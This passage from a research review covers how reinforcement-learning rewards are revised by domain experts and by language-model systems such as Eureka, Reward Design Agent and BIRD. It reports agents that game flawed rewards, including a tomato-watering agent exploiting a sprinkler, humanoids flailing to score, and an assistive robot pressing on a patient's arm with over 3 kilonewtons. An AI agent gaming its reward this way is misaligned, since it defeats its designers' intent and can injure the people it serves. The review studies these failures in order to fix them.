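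A second result covers a version that explores more widely when the comparisons leave too much uncertainty. If returns are a weighted sum of known features, the bound on this version's total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly with √T, so the bound on the average shortfall halves when the number of rounds quadruples. This matches the bounds for earlier methods that learn from comparisons, up to a constant. The researchers switched off the extra exploration in their main experiments because it is impractical for complex rewards.

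### Repairing a reward or learning a new one

The experiments used four tasks, three of them familiar from the work of Pan and colleagues on flawed rewards:

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covid-19 lockdowns | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
| Insulin doses | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Imitates a few runs by a standard controller | 1,521 |
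| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs by a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Rewards a sprinkler that makes tomatoes look watered | Learned on a grid with fewer tomatoes | 361 |

After two rounds, repairing the written reward gave better agents than learning a reward from scratch on every task except traffic, where the two methods performed about equally well. The researchers later repeated the experiment to get nine runs per task. Repair was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round on the same three tasks, and no alternative was significantly better than repair after the comparisons began.

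Even after 1,800 comparisons on the tomato grid, the reward function learned from scratch gave the agent reward for standing on a tomato, so the agent stayed at one tomato instead of watering them all. The agent in Hungry Thirsty failed similarly by drinking forever, but here the mistake came from comparisons of whole trajectories. Such comparisons therefore don't guarantee that the learned reward, summed over a trajectory, will favor the intended behavior.

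Both the reference policy and the extra terms in the loss helped. With an alternative method that compared the agent's trajectories only with one another, the agent kept heading for the sprinkler, and the learned reward function assigned value to the tomatoes on the way. With cross-entropy loss alone, the method overvalued what the reference policy did and performed worse. An untrained, random reference policy worked about as well as the usual ones. This is convenient, but the guarantee of matching the reference is almost useless when the reference is random.

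The written reward must contain some useful information. When the researchers replaced it with a random neural network, repair failed on the tomato grid. They suggest learning from scratch in such cases. Longer training on a repaired reward was harmless or helpful in the traffic and lockdown tasks, but eventually made the insulin agent worse. The repaired insulin reward evidently still had a flaw that the earlier agents hadn't exploited.

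One round has 6,241 comparisons, which would take a person about 52 hours at 30 seconds each. An expert could perhaps do less work by ranking the trajectories instead, since the pairs come from only 158 of them, 79 from each policy. A single ranking would determine the preferred trajectory in every pair. The researchers didn't test this, because a program supplied all the judgements.

### More practice with the same reward

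Expert feedback can also show that the agent needs different practice. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025), a team at Electronic Arts trained a goalkeeper for the game EA SPORTS FC 25. At the start, a professional goalkeeper helped them design a reward function that rewarded saves and staying near the line from the ball to the centre of the goal, and penalised jerky movement. Early agents could outperform the game's existing goalkeeper but didn't move like humans, partly because they never got tired.

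After the main training, the team left the reward alone. Professional players and the studio's testers looked for situations that the agent handled badly. For each one, the team:

1. built a training scenario from that situation alone;
2. trained new networks, taking half of each batch of data from earlier training and half from the new scenario;
3. added the new data to the old and moved on to the next failure.

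Each repair took three to six hours, compared with 18 to 24 for the main training. The team repaired three difficult situations in turn, with these success rates:

| Test | Before repairs | After repair 1 | After repair 2 | After repair 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original training scenarios | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Situation 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Situation 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
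| Situation 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |
| Average | 33.0% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 55.2% |

The first two repairs clearly helped. The third gained 14 points in situation 3, its target, but lost 11 in situation 2, so the average barely moved. Sestini and colleagues say that 14% is close to the best result possible in situation 3. A team might reasonably skip that repair, or keep training the agent on all three situations together. To catch such losses, the studio keeps a suite of 344 tests and adds a new one whenever someone finds a problem.

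Even before these repairs, the agent saved 73.5% of shots in an automatic test, compared with 65.6% for the existing goalkeeper. An experienced player who didn't know which goalkeeper was in use scored 25.3% of the time against the agent and 29.1% against the existing goalkeeper. Chance could explain a gap of that size over 400 games. The studio has since adopted the method for the series.

More practice is the better remedy when the reward already favours the right behaviour but the agent has seldom met the situation. A goalkeeper that lets in a goal earns nothing for a save, so saving the shot already scores higher. GT Sophy's slow driving 60 metres behind an opponent was a similar case. More practice won't help when the reward favours the fault. An agent that practised near the tomato grid's sprinkler would only get better at exploiting it. The goalkeeper team also proposes new scenarios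 for exploits that testers discover, but it should first check which behaviour scores higher.

### What experts can see and agree on

The simulated user in the ITERS experiments followed an exact rule, and the one in the reward-repair experiments judged by the intended reward, though with random mistakes. Human experts have neither an exact rule nor the intended reward to judge by, and may not notice a fault at all. An insulin run lasts 5,760 steps, and few physicians could compare two by eye. In the lockdown task, the missing reward component is political cost, which an epidemiologist looking at infection curves might not consider. Raters of assistive robots had trouble because contact force doesn't show up on video. Shorter clips would make it easier to locate a fault, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided them because people's judgements of clips don't match the sum of the rewards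 in them.

Experts also disagree. The Gran Turismo judges agreed on 78.5% of pairs, which would mean each was right about 88% of the time if they made independent mistakes at the same rate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested noisier judgements only on the tomato grid. A slight increase in noise did no harm there, but performance fell when they doubled the noise, which would reduce a judge's accuracy from 90% to 75%. More judges can average out mistakes, but some disagreements are about what good driving is. A reward learned from both cautious and aggressive drivers might suit neither, so a team would have to decide which kind of driving it wants before collecting comparisons.

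Most of these methods also work only if the fault turns up before deployment. Nobody can mark a trajectory the agent hasn't produced, and GT Sophy's ramming came to light only about a week before its race. The search by He and Dragan makes early discovery more likely, but they warn that it may miss failures if real conditions differ greatly from those available in development. Inverse reward design can protect against a fault that nobody has seen, as long as the robot has a safe alternative, such as turning back from lava. A car already sliding towards a wall may not have one.

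## Handing the revisions to a language model

A learned correction is a neural network, so a racing driver or a physician can't read it to check what it penalises. Researchers have also automated revisions while keeping the reward as ordinary code. A language model writes and edits the code in place of the reward designer, and a program trains and tests the agents.

### From one draft to the next

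Much of this work builds on *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which used OpenAI's GPT-4. The system, also called Eureka, works in rounds:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any reward code, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A program trains an agent on each working reward and scores the agents on the task metric.
3. The program keeps the reward whose agent scored highest.
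4. The language model receives that reward again, with a log of how each component and the task metric changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

Five rounds can require training 80 agents, and the researchers ran the whole search five times per task. Their simulator was fast enough for this, but agents like GT Sophy train far too slowly for a search of this size.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an October 2026 comparison of such systems, follows one round from an actual run of Eureka in which a robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the checks for coding errors. The program trained an agent on each for a million steps. The agent trained on reward A succeeded 89% of the time, and the one trained on reward H never succeeded. The program kept A and sent the language model a log of A's components, which included "reach",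 "press" and "center". The language model then revised A into reward A′.

The log matters because a success rate alone doesn't show why an agent fails. If the reward for reaching rises and levels off while the reward for pressing stays at zero, the arm is probably getting to the button without pressing it. When the Eureka team removed the component values from the log and left only the task metric, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

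Eureka can change a number, change a formula or add a component. An example in the paper makes all three changes to the reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object. The first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so it rewarded the hand for staying away. The revision replaced this with a term that is highest when a finger is closest. It also added a penalty for spinning too fast, but the printed formula is 0.2 × e^(−5x), where x is how far the speed exceeds a limit. This subtracts 0.12 when the speed is 0.1 over the limit and only about 0.001 when it is 1 over, so the penalty shrinks as the speed rises. Anyone who plotted the formula would notice the mistake. It might not be visible in the training log, because a penalty near zero would also suggest that the agent is spinning slowly.

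### Comparing Eureka with human-written rewards

Ma, Liang and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The 83% seems to include ties, because in their breakdown Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total.

The experts were the reinforcement-learning researchers who had created the tasks. All the agents used learning settings tuned for the human-written rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka chose its rewards by the same task metric used in the comparison, after training hundreds of agents per task, and the researchers may have tried far fewer. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of a large automated search than for a language model's skill at each revision. When Afonso and colleagues gave a language model and one expert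 the same number of tries at tuning a racing reward, the expert's best agent was more reliable.

On some tasks, the Eureka team also started the search from the human-written reward. The search then produced better rewards than either the human or Eureka had alone, even where the human's reward was poor. The team suggests that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. That would fit the mistakes people made in Hungry Thirsty.

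A follow-up, *DrEureka* (2024), tested the approach on real four-legged robots. Robots using its policies walked 34% faster and 20% farther than those using policies from an existing human-designed setup. The language model also chose how to vary the simulator's physics during training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone.

### Judging behaviour from images

Eureka needs a task metric to choose between agents, and that metric may not measure how an agent does the task. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, June 2026) gives an example. A simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it, but Eureka's agent threw the package to the target.

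Their system uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with a component for each. After training, it receives frames from each agent's runs and scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, with an explanation. The program keeps the reward with the highest average score, and the model revises the subtasks and the code.

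In one round, the humanoid leaned its torso against the package instead of using its hands. The vision-language model gave the hand-placement subtask 0.5 and rewrote it to require both hands. It then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact values, so the agent earns nothing for moving the package if either value is 0. This removes the incentive to lean, as Knox and colleagues recommend for loopholes.

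The agent was delivering the package reliably by the second round, when it was still leaning on it. Its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the five rounds, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward. The averages over all 16 tasks were:

| Reward | Tabletop tasks: followed instruction | Tabletop tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: followed instruction | Humanoid tasks: success |
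| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the tabletop tasks, Eureka's numerical log worked nearly as well as images. The gap was larger on the humanoid tasks, but it depends on scores from GPT-4.1, the vision-language model that rated how well agents followed instructions. No human raters checked those scores. GPT-5, which guided the search, comes from the same company as GPT-4.1, and the two models may make the same errors.

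The system also has trouble when subtasks compete. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the agent from trying to throw it.

### Which parts of the search help

The dozens of variations on this loop are hard to compare because each paper uses its own tasks, language models and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a shared program in which each method is a list of settings. The paper implements 14 published methods and compares six of them on 21 robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. REvolve, which develops several groups of rewards side by side, did best on three of the four sets of tasks and came behind Reward Design Agent on the fourth. No other method consistently outperformed the rest.

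They also switched 30 individual design choices on and off, and only four clearly helped:

- testing the saved version of each agent that had earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version;
- summarising the feedback for the language model;
- choosing between rewards by task success;
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

With 30 comparisons, about one might look helpful by chance. The first choice picks a better version of the agent without changing the reward, and GT Sophy's team also found that picking step important. Giving the language model the simulator's source code, tips on writing rewards or a log of each component showed no clear benefit. The log result conflicts with Eureka's 28.6% drop. Newer language models may need less help, but the BIRD team didn't vary the model, and the tasks also differed.

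The team then built two simple recipes. They started from Reward Design Agent and tried 24 configurations on four tasks, stopping when one scored 0.21 higher than the original on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting recipe, ERA-U, makes five additions. The language model describes its design before writing code, and the program tests each agent's best saved version. The vision-language model gives a continuous score twice and receives numbers from the simulator along with the images. A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher. ERA-U never uses the benchmark's scores during the search. The second recipe, ERA-S, differs only in ranking rewards by the reference reward that the benchmark supplies with each task. The language model never receives that reward's code.

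ERA-S ranked first over the 21 tasks and ERA-U second, and the order held without the tasks used in development. Elsewhere the paper says that ERA-U ranked above every supervised method except REvolve, so those two were presumably close. Both ERA methods start each new agent from the best one so far, while REvolve trains every agent from scratch, so some of their lead over REvolve could come from extra training. Extra training can't explain the whole lead, because Reward Design Agent also starts each new agent from the best one so far and ranked lower.

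All the methods gained less from later rounds. BIRD suggests this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients. It also measures how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task, and rose in 10. A smaller distance didn't predict a better agent either. *MLREF* (2026), which BIRD doesn't include, tries to go beyond coefficient tuning by assembling rewards from a pool of reusable components, and reports gains over earlier methods of 25.2% on locomotion and 6.6% on manipulation.

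Some of the benefit of revising may come from better instructions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied small grid worlds in which an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Many of the language model's first drafts failed because the agent could collect bonuses without finishing, or because the draft used the simulator's data incorrectly. In one task, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% after automatic diagnosis and revision. But when the prompt for the first draft included the same warnings about common failures as the revision prompt, revising made no statistically clear difference in any of six tests. Picking the best of four drafts was also competitive with revising.

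Screening rewards before training could save time. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) skip training with a revised reward if it doesn't rank earlier successful runs above failed ones. They compare average reward per step because successful runs often end sooner and can collect less total reward than long failures. Their agents matched or beat agents trained with expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 tasks. But the BIRD team tried a similar check, requiring each reward to score an expert controller above a random one, and it rejected none of about 600 rewards. Rewards from current language models may rarely fail such an easy test.

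### High scores for strange behaviour

To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the BIRD paper's authors rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether the agent had completed the task and, on most clips, how natural it looked. Nine of the 67 clips of learned humanoid policies scored above 75% on the reference reward, and all nine looked unnatural. Some of the robots flailed wildly when they were supposed to walk or crawl.

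The team then wrote two controllers by hand that earned about as much, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. This is strong evidence that the reference reward was flawed, and it doesn't depend on which gaits the raters preferred. Methods that select rewards by such a score will favour any draft that exploits its flaws, even if the language model never sees the formula.

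A more serious case came from Assistax, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot assists a patient. A robot that had to scratch an itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on Assistax's separate reward for the patient's preferences.

The raters' judgements of task completion matched the benchmark scores well on some tasks and poorly on others:

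| Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple moving robots) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (helping a patient) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark, where contact is hard to see on video. On HumanoidBench, they were harsher, because the score rewards upright forward motion that they didn't consider walking. So the benchmark is probably the better guide for Assistax, and the raters are probably better for HumanoidBench. The figures are rough, since the 95% interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76, HumanoidBench has only two tasks, and both raters knew what the study was about.

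Vision-language models have similar trouble. Among high-scoring agents, Claude Opus 5's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that relies on such ratings may therefore stop improving once its agents are fairly good. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme error, in which three vision-language models gave a robot dog's trot an average of 3.94 out of 5, although the trot scored 0% on a measure that combined staying upright, speed, leg coordination and smoothness.

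Numbers from the simulator can help. Reward Design Agent's vision-language model also receives the value of each reward component, and its criticism of the leaning humanoid included a low value for hand contact. But these values cover only what the reward already measures. If a reward has no term for force, neither the images nor the component values will show that the robot is pressing too hard. ERA-U's additional simulator data could show this if it includes the force and the vision-language model identifies that force as dangerous.

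### What the domain expert still does

The best evidence for keeping a person involved is for having them watch the agent and describe its faults. In Gran Turismo, a person wrote comments on the best agent after each of four rounds, and Ma and colleagues repeated the search with a language model writing the comments instead. All ten final agents stayed within the limits on contact and time off the course when a person wrote the comments, compared with three of ten when the model did. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A simpler version that drafted one reward per round but kept the human comments produced eight acceptable agents, so the comments seem to have mattered more than the number of drafts. One of the paper's authors wrote all the human comments, so the experiment doesn't show how well another expert would do.

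Eureka includes a smaller test of the same idea. A person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in plain words what to change. Of 20 people new to the project, most preferred the resulting agent to the one from the automatic search, although it ran more slowly. The faster agent would have scored higher on the task metric, so someone had to decide that a steadier run was worth the lost speed.

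Choosing between candidates is easier to hand over. The vision-language model in the Gran Turismo study agreed with people on 74% of pairs when it had both video and driving data, nearly as often as people agreed with one another. With video alone, it agreed on only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. People also find some improvements hard to see. Across three gaits, they preferred ROOT's robots to those from other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

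Experts may also be needed to say which quantities matter. Eureka's gains from human-written first drafts support this only indirectly, because those drafts came from reinforcement-learning researchers and also contained working formulas. The Gran Turismo team took care to name and comment the game's variables clearly before giving them to the language model, but didn't test how much this helped.

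Someone also has to check the instructions and the tests. The BIRD team found inaccurate task descriptions, and camera angles that hid what the vision-language model was supposed to judge. The model had scored those clips anyway, and people found the problem by watching them. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often an expert would catch such errors. The scratching robot needed a limit on force. A simulator can measure the force exactly, but someone has to choose the limit. The team judged the robot's force against an international standard for robots that work alongside people. A specialist in patient care would have to decide whether a patient's arm needs a lower limit.
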